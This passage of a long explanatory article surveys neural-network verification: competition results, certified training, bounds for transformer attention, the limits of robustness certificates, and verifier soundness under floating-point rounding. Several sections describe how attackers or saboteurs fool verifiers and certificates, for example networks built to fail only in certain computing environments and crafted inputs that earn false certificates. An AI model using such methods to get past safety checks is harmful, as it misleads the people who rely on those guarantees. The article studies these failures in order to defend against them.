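VGG-16, the exception, has 138 million parameters, as many as the largest classifier that Huang and colleagues examined in 2016 under simplifying assumptions. Some of the 18 specifications let only a single pixel change, while others let all 150,528 pixel values change at once. However, Ladner and colleagues don't state in their description how large these changes are, and tiny changes are much easier to verify because they leave most ReLUs fixed on or off. The 18 proofs show that verifiers can now compute useful bounds for a network of this size, but not that VGG-16 resists changes as large as an attacker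 would use.

No tool proved any of the 45 road-sign instances, in which each pixel value could change by between 1 and 15. The road-sign networks restrict most of their parameters to +1 or −1 to save memory and energy, which also makes their outputs change in jumps. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 instances and left nine undecided.

Selection can also make the competition harder. For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the vision transformers, the designers removed images that plain CROWN could already verify, which explains why SuperSimple proved nothing there. From the vision transformer benchmark, they also removed images for which an attack had found an adversarial example. This makes false proofs hard to detect, including any from ACT, which came tenth overall but reported proofs for all 200 of the benchmark's instances, against 123 for the winner.

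Because of this selection, the competition scores do not estimate the share of ordinary images on which a network can be verified. The winning team also proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, although its own tool left many instances undecided on several of them.

### Networks trained to be verified

Applying a verifier to an entire test set gives a better estimate. Ladner and colleagues did this for six image classifiers whose developers had used certified training. They ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet has small pictures in 200 classes, and the "wide" networks have more units in each layer.

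| Images and largest change per value | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
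| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the sum of the last two columns. For changes of up to 2/255 on CIFAR-10, that is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide one. The wide network may be more robust, but the verifier is too slow to establish it.

For changes of up to 8/255, the main problem is the standard network itself, not slow verification. Even if every undecided image were robust, no verifier could certify the network on more than 36.8% of images, because on the rest it either gets the unaltered picture wrong or has a counterexample.

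Verification takes considerable computing time even for such small pictures. Of the 60,000 attempts, 2,994 ran out of time, and at 1,000 seconds each, these alone took about 35 days of computing. Ladner and colleagues conclude that exact verification is becoming a major bottleneck for certified training, because better training has little practical value if the guarantee takes too much computing to establish. The competition included 60 of these properties, 18 of them chosen from those that had timed out. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60.

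### Why transformers are harder

Transformers divide their input into tokens, such as words or patches of an image, and represent each token by a list of numbers. Their characteristic operation, attention, combines information from different tokens:

1. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value.
2. It multiplies the query of one token with the key of every token, entry by entry, and adds the products. This gives one score for each key.
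3. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one.
4. The output is the average of the values with these weights.

An attention head is a single unit that performs all four steps, and a layer usually has several. The second step causes most of the difficulty. If an attacker can alter the whole input, both factors in each product vary, so the result is not linear even when the network contains no ReLUs.

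A verifier can enclose such a product between flat surfaces, much as it encloses a ReLU between straight lines. If a query entry q lies between q₁ and q₂, and a key entry k between k₁ and k₂, then (q − q₁)(k₂ − k) cannot be negative. Multiplying this out gives

qk ≤ k₂q + q₁k − q₁k₂.

The same argument with (q₂ − q)(k − k₁) gives a second limit,

qk ≤ k₁q + q₂k − q₂k₁.

If both entries lie between −1 and 1, the first limit is q − k + 1 and the second is k − q + 1. At q = 1 and k = −1, the second limit equals the true product, −1, while the first is 3. At q = −1 and k = 1, the two limits swap values.

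Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, point out that the leading earlier method always used the first limit. Using the smaller of the two limits everywhere would give a tighter bound, but that bound is no longer flat, and passing it through many layers would take exponential time. They therefore write the smaller limit with a ReLU, since the smaller of two numbers a and b is a − ReLU(a − b). The verifier can then use the lines developed for ReLUs and adjust their slopes by gradient methods.

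They tested this on ten models that judge whether a text is positive or negative, including TinyBERT, a smaller version of the language model BERT. The property to verify was that the judgement stays the same when the numbers representing selected words change by up to a given distance. On most of the 1,400 tasks, the new bounds were clearly tighter than the old ones, though they took longer to compute. Liu and colleagues still describe transformer verification as being at a very early stage.

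When such a bound fails, users cannot tell whether the model is fragile or the verifier is too crude. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) addresses this problem for a single attention head. If only the keys and values vary, a computer can find the exact worst case in polynomial time for common kinds of region. If the query varies too, the problem is NP-hard even with two tokens. Softmax does not cause this difficulty, although many researchers blame it.

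Ataei's own bound has a maximum error that shrinks with the square of the permitted change. Halving the change roughly halves how far the output can move but cuts the maximum error to about a quarter, so the bound is relatively more accurate for small changes. On all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, the bound was tighter than those from CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of four to twenty.

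### How far language models are out of reach

Each of those heads has about 197,000 weights, whereas GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters. Ataei's bounds cover what one head adds to the model's calculation when its inputs change, not the whole model's output.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also proves statements about individual heads in BERT-tiny, a very small model. When the input region let every number change by up to 0.002, the bounds were too loose to distinguish two different heads. The method could distinguish them when the researchers instead fitted the region to sets of five paraphrases, so a region's shape can matter as much as its size.

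The competition's sentence filters come closer to a practical use. One recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, and the other recognises medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the small filter then classifies. The verifier checks a box that contains the lists for many rewordings of one sentence. In 662 of the 1,080 cases, the filter misclassified some point in the box. The proofs for the other 418 cover only the 4,000-parameter filter, not the language model that produces its input.

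*BlockCert* (2025) works with a much larger model, TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. It replaces the model's layers, called blocks, with simplified versions and bounds how far the final output can drift from the original. If the replacement for block i is off by at most εᵢ, and each later block j can enlarge a difference by a factor of at most Lⱼ, then the total error is at most

Σᵢ εᵢ · (product of Lⱼ over all later blocks j).

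A proof assistant has checked this theorem, but the numbers that go into it are less certain. The errors were measured on a sample of inputs, and the limits on how much the blocks enlarge differences had to be assumed. The paper explicitly does not claim a guarantee for all possible inputs.

Memory is another obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the work of α,β-CROWN between two graphics processors. For a network with one extremely wide layer, this cut the memory needed on each from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But once the verifier splits a problem into cases, it has to store adjustable slopes for the units in every case, and these soon take up far more memory than the weights. A digit classifier with 1.5 megabytes of weights needed about 1.5 gigabytes for slopes, so dividing the weights saved nothing. One of the competition's vision transformers has 0.3 megabytes of weights, yet verifying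 it took about a gigabyte on each processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the slopes must be divided as well. They have not yet tried more than two processors.

That vision transformer has about 75,000 parameters. The largest version of Llama 3.1, a language model whose weights Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion. That is more than five million times as many as the vision transformer and about 3,000 times as many as VGG-16. The developers of the leading commercial models generally do not publish how many parameters those models have.

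For models of this size, some researchers aim for a weaker guarantee. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) seeks a reliable limit on the probability of rare unsafe output, whereas earlier methods only estimated it. Like the bound from a red-team test that finds no failures, such a limit does not rule out a prompt that causes harm.

Another approach is to base the proof on an understanding of how the network works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied small transformers that output the largest of K numbers. The correct answer is defined exactly for every input, so the paper could prove a lower bound on accuracy over *all* inputs instead of robustness around a few.

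One way to prove such a bound is to run the network on every possible input. For four numbers between 0 and 63, that means about 17 million (64⁴) inputs. For ten words from a vocabulary of 50,000, it would mean about 10⁴⁷. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs by working out from the trained weights how the network finds the largest number. They devised 102 proof strategies and tested them on networks from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and a more faithful account of how it works gave tighter bounds.

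The main obstacle was a problem called compounding structureless errors. Parts of a trained network deviate slightly from any simple explanation, with no pattern that a short proof could use. The proof must then assume the worst case for each deviation, and together these assumptions can make the bound too weak to be useful.

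## Does a proof of robustness show that the classifier is right?

A proof of local robustness shows only that a classifier gives the same answer throughout a region, and that answer may be wrong. Gross and colleagues, by contrast, proved bounds on accuracy.

### Stable but wrong

Cullen and colleagues point out that a certified radius is a safe distance from the nearest input that gets a different class, though researchers usually present it as a safe distance from the nearest adversarial example. If the classifier is right about a picture, the nearest input with a different class may well be an adversarial example. But if an attacker has already altered the picture and fooled the classifier, that nearest input may be a harmless picture that the classifier gets right.

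One example is a classifier that ignores its input and returns the same class 75% of the time. Randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5 gives it a certified radius of 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.75), or 0.34, for every possible picture, including pure noise. But if there are ten equally common classes, it is right 10% of the time.

Readers would see the problem with this classifier in its published score. Certified accuracy counts only test images that the classifier gets right, so it would score 10%, even though every image has a certificate. In use, nobody has the correct label to check the prediction against. The user gets a valid certificate with every prediction but learns nothing about the picture.

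Published figures often don't show what share of a real classifier's certified predictions are right. In the test by Ladner and colleagues, the standard CIFAR-10 network trained for changes of up to 2/255 had a certified accuracy of 66.0%, meaning that it classified this share of the images correctly and the verifier proved those predictions stable. The network misclassified 16.5% of the unaltered images, but the results don't show how many of these errors the verifier could also prove stable. Depending on that number, between 80% (66.0 out of 82.5) and 100% of the certified predictions on the test set were right. For the standard network trained for changes of up to 8/255, the lower limit is 45%. Developers could replace these limits with an exact figure by running the verifier on the misclassified images too.

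Cullen and colleagues also conclude that a certificate does not reveal whether someone has attacked the input. This is true of a certificate on its own, but if the attacker's alterations have a known limit, a certificate can show that no attack changed the answer. Suppose a picture arrives with a certified radius of 0.5, and no attacker can make an alteration longer than 0.3. The original picture is then within the certified region, so the classifier would have given it the same class. Cullen and colleagues accept this, and add that the answer may still be wrong.

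An attacker who wants a certified wrong answer must therefore start from an image that the classifier gets right and move it at least as far as the radius certified for the altered image. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) describes how to create such altered images, which receive strong certificates for the wrong class.

### Can certificates do harm?

Cullen and colleagues go further and argue that certificates may harm security. The constant classifier shows that a certificate can be uninformative, but not that adding certificates makes a system less safe. That claim depends on two other arguments.

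Cullen and colleagues believe that a company that buys a "guaranteed" classifier may decide it needs no other protection, even though the guarantee covers only one kind of alteration. This is plausible, but they don't claim to have measured it.

Certificates can also help attackers. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses them to skip regions that contain no adversarial examples and, after finding one, to shrink the alteration while keeping the input misclassified. The attack assumes deep access to the model, and an attacker with that much access could calculate the certificates without being given them. Even with this help, no attack can succeed within a correct certified radius.

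Defenders of certification can reply that partial protection is better than none, and that researchers currently develop these methods for specialists who know their limits. Cullen and colleagues answer that the word "guarantee" will mislead non-specialists, and that false confidence may lead users to neglect other defences.

Their argument is convincing as a warning about how developers advertise and share certificates, but it gives little reason to stop calculating them. Their own proposals are consistent with this. They want only people with trusted access to the model to see its certificates, and developers to explain what a radius means for the data in question. A distance of 2 from a picture may include all the other pictures in one dataset and none in another.

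### From 6,000 pictures to the next one

Suppose a verifier certifies 6,000 of 10,000 test images, each with the correct class. It has then proved 6,000 theorems, each about one image and its neighbourhood. A new photograph will almost never fall within any of these neighbourhoods. For CIFAR-10 images and changes of up to 2/255, each neighbourhood takes up at most (4/255)³⁰⁷² of the space of possible images, and all 6,000 together take up less than one part in 10⁵⁵⁰⁰.

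Any claim about the next photograph is therefore statistical. Certified accuracy estimates the probability

P( the verifier proves that f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ),

where the picture x and its correct label y come from the data distribution. The words "for every" apply to the alterations of one picture, while the probability applies to the choice of picture. If the 10,000 images are independent, the exact method for test scores gives 95% confidence that this probability is at least 59.2%. The wide CIFAR-10 network that Ladner and colleagues tested comes close to this example. It had 6,028 certified images, which gives a lower bound of 59.5%.

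This bound depends on the same conditions as any other test score. If a hospital or a car maker changes its cameras, the 6,000 theorems remain true because they concern stored pictures and fixed parameters, but the figure of 59.2% no longer applies. Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024) also point out in *VeriFlow* that local proofs need a high-quality dataset just as testing does. Goodfellow and Papernot noted in 2017 that nobody can list all the points around which a classifier should give a constant answer, because nobody can imagine every natural input in advance.

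Unlike an ordinary test score, the 59.2% holds even if an attacker finds the worst permitted alteration of every picture. But it does not hold if the attacker can also choose the picture. Among ten random pictures, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one has no certificate (1 − 0.6¹⁰). The classifier may get that picture wrong without any alteration, a permitted alteration may fool it, or the verifier may have run out of time.

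A user can also run the verifier on each new picture. This gives a proof about the picture the user wants classified, but without a label the proof shows only that the prediction is stable. The evidence that the prediction is correct still comes from the test set.

### Small changes and real changes

Most robustness proofs cover small changes to pixel values. Goodfellow and Papernot explain that researchers choose small neighbourhoods because people agree that every picture in them shows the same thing. The full set of pictures that show the same thing is presumably larger, more irregular in shape and harder to specify.

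Even a tiny change to a picture can fall outside a robustness proof. If the limit is 8/255 for each value, the proof does not cover a picture in which one value changes by 9/255. A reader would hardly notice if a vertical stroke 20 pixels tall in a handwritten digit moved sideways by one pixel, but 20 pixels would turn from black to white and 20 from white to black. Each of those 40 pixels would change by the full brightness range, about 32 times the limit. The length of the whole change would be √40, or about 6.3, while the randomized smoothing results for ImageNet stopped at a radius of 3. Rotating the picture changes pixels along edges in the same way, and fog can change nearly every pixel.

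Verifiers can work with more realistic changes if someone can describe them in numbers. MetaRoom, a benchmark in the 2026 verification competition, does this for the movement of a robot's camera. Its networks assign indoor pictures to 20 classes, and the camera may move along one axis or turn about another. The benchmark gives the lowest and highest value that each pixel can take during the movement, calculated from a detailed three-dimensional model of the scene. The verifier must prove that the class stays the same when all 5,376 values vary independently between these limits.

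The movements can be as small as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. Turning a camera by that angle shifts its aim on a wall 3 metres away by about 0.013 millimetres. A range of 0.01 millimetres in each direction covers 0.02 millimetres, so covering one centimetre of travel would take 500 adjoining ranges. One degree of rotation would take 2,000, and every combination of the two would take a million.

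The method also includes pictures that no camera could take. A movement along one axis produces a single sequence of pictures, in which all the pixels change together. The verifier lets each pixel vary separately, so it must also account for an enormous number of impossible combinations. The robot may never encounter a counterexample found among them.

### Boxes of sentences

Rewording a sentence is harder to describe in numbers than moving a camera. The competition's sentence filters come from a benchmark called safeNLP. Its designers made variants of each sentence by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase the whole sentence. Each variant is converted to a list of 30 numbers, called an embedding, and the sentence's box is the smallest one that contains the embeddings of all its variants.

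The box can miss a paraphrase. Suppose the 30 numbers vary independently and the designers use n random variants. For each number, the chance that a new variant falls between the lowest and highest values so far is (n − 1)/(n + 1). For all 30 numbers, the chance is this fraction to the 30th power, which is 0.2% for ten variants and 55% for 100. Real embeddings do not vary independently, so these figures are only a rough guide. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues measured the actual share in *NLP Verification* (2024), the research behind the benchmark. Their best verifiable boxes contained less than half of new sentences (47.67% and 28.74%).

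Casadio and colleagues consider 47.67% encouraging because the boxes take up only a tiny part of the embedding space. This is a fair point, since most of that space may correspond to no sentence at all. For the same reason, volume alone is a poor measure of what a proof covers.

But parts of a box may also contain no sentences. A box with 30 dimensions has about a billion corners, and most of them may be far from any of the variants that define the box. The verifier found a point that the filter misclassified in 662 of the 1,080 cases, but those points may not correspond to sentences. Each one refutes the specification, but it shows a practical fault only if someone can find a matching sentence.

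A box may also contain a sentence with a different meaning. For example, "Are you a human resources manager?" might fall in a box built around "Are you a human?" If the filter classifies "Are you a human?" correctly, a proof that it gives everything in the box the same label would also prove that it misclassifies the other sentence.

### Properties that people can write down

Wayne (2026), who teaches TLA+, a language for describing and checking software designs, warns in *What TLA+ can and can't check* against expecting too much from formal methods: "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify!" Some useful properties of neural networks do not depend on small changes around labelled examples. The next table gives five kinds of such properties. The fairness definition comes from Abu Zaid and colleagues, and the other four from competition benchmarks.

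| Property | What the verifier has to prove | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Physical rules | A network that plans power flows never breaks the grid's limits by more than a set tolerance | Electricity demand close to a case with a known solution |
| Monotonicity | A larger input never leads to a smaller output | A stated range, often around one example |
| Fairness between pairs | Two inputs that differ only in a sensitive attribute get the same output | All such pairs |
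| Safety of a controlled system | A system that starts in a safe state stays safe | All states within fixed limits |
| Correctness on generated images | The classifier is right about every image that a generative model produces | A region of the generative model's inputs |

One rule for the power grid is that the power supplied at each node must equal the power that flows out along the lines. Engineers know this rule exactly, just as they know what an aircraft should do when another approaches from the left. Most of these neural networks output numbers rather than classes, which also makes physical rules easier to state.

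Monotonicity and fairness both compare two runs of the same network. Until 2026, the competition's standard format for specifications could not express such a comparison directly. A new version can, and the competition's extended track used it for 50 monotonicity problems based on the collision-avoidance networks. For a classifier f and a sensitive attribute s, the fairness condition is

f(x) = f(x′) for all x and x′ that agree in every attribute except s.

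A proof covers every possible pair of applicants. But a loan classifier that rejects everyone passes, and so could one that discriminates through other attributes, such as a postcode that reveals an applicant's ethnic group.

Safety conditions for a controlled system can give a much stronger guarantee. In the benchmark called cersyve, a network marks some states of a system, such as combinations of a vehicle's position and speed, as safe. The verifier has to prove that every state marked safe obeys the safety rules and that the controller leads from every such state to another state marked safe. If both hold, a system that starts in a marked state stays in marked states and so obeys the rules forever. The proof uses no test set and covers the entire permitted range of states, but the systems have only two to six state variables.

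The proof also depends on an accurate description of how the system moves. In a related benchmark on the stability of a small drone, the designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to imitate them. A proof then applies to the network, and engineers need separate evidence that the real drone behaves the same way.

### Inputs from a generative model

A generative model, a network that turns a few numbers into an image, can represent changes that are hard to capture with limits on individual pixels. In one benchmark, a model slants a handwritten digit in various ways, and the verifier has to prove that a classifier still recognises it. In another, a model draws a road scene with a car at a requested distance, a second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks that the estimate is close to the requested distance. Nobody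 has to label the pictures, because the requested distance serves as the correct answer. But if the model draws the car at the wrong distance, the second network can pass the check by making the same error.

Abu Zaid and colleagues use a generative model to solve a different problem. When a verifier searches all possible images for a fault, it often finds one in meaningless noise. They wanted to restrict the search to typical inputs, so they trained a type of generative model called a flow. A flow F turns a list of random numbers z into an image, and it can also be run backwards. Theirs stretches volumes by the same factor everywhere, so the most probable images come from the most probable lists. The most typical images, with total probability q under the model, are then exactly those with

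|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_d| ≤ r(q),

where r(q) is a limit that can be calculated in advance. A verifier can easily handle this condition, because it consists of linear inequalities.

In an experiment on a classifier of handwritten digits, the property to verify was that whenever the classifier answers 0 or 9, it is highly confident. The verifier's counterexamples were noise without the flow, but with it they came from the range of typical digits, which made them more informative about weaknesses that could matter in use.

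If q is 99%, the proof does not cover the 1% of inputs that are least typical under the flow. These may include the rare groups on which a classifier is most likely to fail. An attacker can also send an atypical input on purpose. And since the flow learns from a set of examples, it may have the same gaps as the classifier's training data.

### A contrast from ordinary software

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 points where engineers already fed random inputs into the libraries to test them. For every input under 64 megabytes, the program must exit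 normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

A program should not crash on any file, however strange, so a specification of this property can cover every file without labelled examples or a notion of a typical input. The existing tests already contained most of what was needed for the specifications, and OpenNET's Russian report on the project (2026) explains that software converted the tests into formal specifications automatically.

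OpenNET also reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a format for compressed data, conforms to the published standard. This proof goes beyond showing that the code doesn't crash. It is possible because the standard defines what the code should do, just as arithmetic defined what Dijkstra's circuit should do.

Keles compares software to a car. A database is like the engine, which engineers can describe precisely, while a user interface is like the seat, for which no formula exists. An image classifier resembles both, because its calculations are as well defined as a database's, but whether its answer is right depends on what people see in the picture. Claude might be able to prove that no picture can crash the program that runs a classifier, but the classifier could still label every stop sign as a speed limit sign.

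## Does the proof hold for the program that actually runs?

A verifier usually proves a statement about the network as if it calculated with exact real numbers. The program in a car or a hospital rounds almost every result, so it computes a slightly different function. The verifier is also a program and may contain mistakes. Either problem can leave the deployed classifier without the guarantee its developer reports, even if the specification is right.

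### Rounding

Many networks run in single precision, a number format that keeps 24 binary digits. Every whole number up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216) fits exactly, but the next one does not, so the computer rounds 2²⁴ + 1 back to 2²⁴. In single precision, therefore,

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0.

Double precision keeps 53 binary digits and gives the correct answer, 1. It has the same problem with larger numbers, and the order of the steps also matters. For example, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

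A unit in a neural network may add up thousands of products. The order in which they are added depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs the program handles at once. It can also change between runs when a processor computes many parts of a sum in parallel.

*No Soundness in the Real World* distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the network's real-number output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed program can produce. Many verifiers carefully account for rounding in their own calculations, but this only ensures theoretical soundness. Running a verifier with unlimited precision would not make it practically sound, because the deployed program would still round.

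The researchers tested verifiers on a classifier of handwritten digits that they had altered to work normally in some computing environments and fail in others. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another, running on a graphics processor, classified 0.11% correctly when it received images one at a time and 98.11% when it received them in groups of ten.

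They then gave such networks to eight verifiers: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. A verifier passed if it certified none of 100 test images. All eight failed on a network that depended on precision. Three further networks depended on the order of additions. Every verifier passed on the easiest, four passed on the next (DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono), and none passed on the hardest. The researchers attribute the four successes to luck, since nothing in those methods guarantees them. The hardest network is weaker evidence than the others, because it behaved normally in all eight environments they tried. They argue that verifiers should catch it anyway, since working out every order that a complex system might use is very hard.

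These networks were built to fail, like the backdoored classifiers of Goldwasser and colleagues, but the trigger is the computing environment rather than a secret key. An ordinary accuracy test on the deployed system would have exposed the versions that failed there, but it could miss subtler sabotage that changed only a few answers.

Two papers from 2021 had already exploited rounding. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) credits Jia and Rinard with being the first to show that rounding can make complete verifiers issue false certificates. They searched for inputs almost exactly at distance ε from the point where the class changes, so that a tiny error could change the result. Zombori and colleagues instead built a network that caused numerical errors in the verifier's solver. That network still fooled three of the eight verifiers in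 the later tests.

### Proofs that allow for rounding

If the deployed program always uses one known number format and order of operations, a verifier can follow the same steps with intervals, rounding each lower limit down and each upper limit up. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that the resulting bounds contain the program's output. If the order is unknown, the verifier would have to find the one that gives the lowest result. Sorting the numbers by size does not always produce that order, and the researchers suspect that finding it is NP-hard.

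Fixed-point arithmetic stores every number as a multiple of one fixed step, such as 1/1,024, so sums are exact in any order unless they exceed the largest number the format can hold. Products still need rounding, but the error has a known limit. The developer has to convert the network to this format, then verify and deploy the same converted version.

Murray kept the usual floating-point formats and worked with Lipschitz certificates. Here, a certificate requires the predicted class to lead every other class by a margin greater than Lε, where L limits how fast that margin can change. Tobler and colleagues had built a certifier that checks this condition in exact fractions and formally proved its code correct, but their proof assumed that the network calculates with real numbers.

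Murray found false certificates from this certifier for three image classifiers in single precision. The distances involved were between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far too small to matter in practice. A search among ordinary digital images found no false certificates at distances of 0.141 to 0.3, where Tobler and colleagues had evaluated the classifiers. Murray then altered the weights so that rounding errors became about a million times larger while L stayed the same. The altered digit classifier still got 98.33% of test images right, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For the altered CIFAR-10 classifier, at least 370 certificates were false, or 7.9% of those issued.

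A larger L cannot solve this problem. Rounding can shift a network's output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the rounded network has no Lipschitz constant at all. Murray instead calculates two limits on the rounding error in the margin: E₁ at the original input x, and E₂ at any input within ε of it. For every such input x′:

1. The computed margin at x′ is at least the real-number margin at x′ minus E₂.
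2. The real-number margin at x′ is at least the real-number margin at x minus Lε.
3. The real-number margin at x is at least the computed margin at x minus E₁.

The class therefore stays the same if the computed margin at x is greater than Lε + E₁ + E₂.

The two limits come from a standard result about sums. Whatever the order of addition, the error in a sum of n products is at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the total of their absolute values, plus a tiny allowance for numbers near zero. The value of u depends on the precision. In single precision u is 2⁻²⁴, and for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image the factor is 0.018%. In half precision u is 2⁻¹¹ and the factor is about 350%, so the bound is useless and Murray's certifier does not certify the network.

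The next table shows how many test examples keep their certificates in single precision. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision, measured how far its internal values differed, and used these measurements to tighten the limits.

| Data | Certified if rounding is ignored | Certified with rounding | Certified with rounding and measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
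| Clothing pictures | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Particle collisions | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because rounding errors grow with the size of the input, and CIFAR-10 inputs are very large compared with the change that the certificate allows. The network's size is not the cause, since a network of the same design for handwritten characters lost only 1.2 points.

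Other verifiers lose more proofs when they account for rounding. GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, proved 0.02% of CIFAR-10 images both robust and correctly classified in single precision, compared with 41.26% when it ignored the network's rounding. Murray classes DeepPoly as sound for floating-point networks, but DeepPoly failed two of the tests in *No Soundness in the Real World*. Anyone who relies on a claim of soundness therefore needs to know which number formats and orders of operations it covers.

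Murray's guarantee also requires that the number format be known and that every operation round to the nearest available number. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks, and the guarantee does not cover processors that merge several operations into one step. Murray avoided running the networks in TensorFlow, a common machine-learning library, because it replaces extremely small single-precision numbers with zero. An extension of the theory covers this behaviour, but it has not been implemented.

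### Mistakes in verifiers

A verifier can also give a wrong answer because of an ordinary programming error. Ladner and colleagues report that eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition received penalties in the regular track for incorrect results or missing counterexamples.

| Tool | Penalised answers | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, including 661 on the sentence filters |
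| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on the sentence filters, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on the sentence filters, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on slanted digits, 3 on collision avoidance |
| SobolBox | 2 | Generated road scenes |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The totals include two kinds of error. In the first, a tool declares a property true when another tool has a valid counterexample, so its proof is wrong. In the second, a tool declares a property false without supplying a valid counterexample, though the property may still be false.

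Agate's developer blames part of its poor result on a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. This is consistent with the results on the sentence filters, where 662 properties were false and Agate received 661 penalties. The bug may not explain the 15 penalties Agate received on the power-grid benchmark. α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 properties there, so if those proofs are right, at least eight of the 15 penalties were for calling a true property false.

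The totals also miss some errors, because a tool that wrongly declares a property true is penalized only if another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox searches for the most extreme outputs and declares a property true if none that it finds violates it. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox still received credit for 204 of them, which matched the accepted verdicts although it had not proved them.

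Vibecheck, the AI-written runner-up, received no penalties. That speaks well of it, but it is only a test result.

### Counterexamples and known answers

Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke a specification's limits by a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. For example, if the two-ReLU network has c = 2.0001, its margin is at least 0.0001 everywhere in the square, and a verifier can prove the property. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs, another tool could submit the point (1.0001, 0), just outside the square, where the margin is −0.0001.

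In 2026, a counterexample had to meet the input condition exactly. The organisers ran the network on it in a fixed software environment and ignored the output the tool had reported. If the result violated the property exactly, the counterexample counted and could also refute other tools' proofs. If the result violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool kept its points but no other tool lost any. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the organisers' run also rounds, so borderline cases can still depend on the software.

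Two benchmarks test the verifiers themselves. SAT ReLU turns 100 logical puzzles of the 3-SAT type into networks. Half have a solution, and the designer knows which. Four tools answered all 100 correctly. SoundnessBench has 60 properties, some with counterexamples that its designers hid from projected gradient descent. SuperSimple, which searches with that method, found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45. The organisers plan to explore scoring tools directly against known answers.

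Developers can also run a network on sample inputs and check that every internal value lies within the verifier's bounds, as ACT's developers do. A value outside the bounds reveals a bug, but a bug can remain even if every sampled value lies inside.

### Proofs that another program can check

Users can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, but when the verifier reports that none exists, they have no input to run and must trust the verifier or repeat its work. The verifier can reduce this need for trust by recording the steps of its proof in a form that a much simpler program can check.

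For branch and bound, the record could list the cases and the arithmetic that settles each one. With c = 2.5, one case of the two-ReLU example has both ReLUs on and a margin of 2.5 − 2x₁. If the margin were zero or less, 2x₁ would be at least 2.5. But x₁ is at most 1, and multiplying that limit by 2 gives 2x₁ ≤ 2, a contradiction. For this case, the record only has to state that the limit is multiplied by 2. The checker does the arithmetic in exact fractions and confirms that the cases cover the whole square. This check does not depend on how the verifier chose the cases.

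The drawback of such a record is its length. For the collision-avoidance property that took Reluplex about 1.5 million splits, a full record would have to settle every resulting case. Most computer scientists also believe that some true statements of this type have no short proof. Ladner and colleagues note that research on such proofs is growing, but describe requiring them from competitors as a longer-term goal. Even a correctly checked record applies only to the real-number network unless it also accounts for rounding.

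The alternative is to prove the verifier's code correct once, as Tobler and colleagues did for their certifier. This is easier for Lipschitz certificates than for branch and bound because the program is much smaller. However, their certifier calculated with exact fractions and took tens of hours to find how far the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network can stretch its input. Murray did most of this calculation in double precision and added a proved limit on the rounding error, which cut the time for the whole network to 19.5 seconds. Certifying each image then took 6 to 14 milliseconds.

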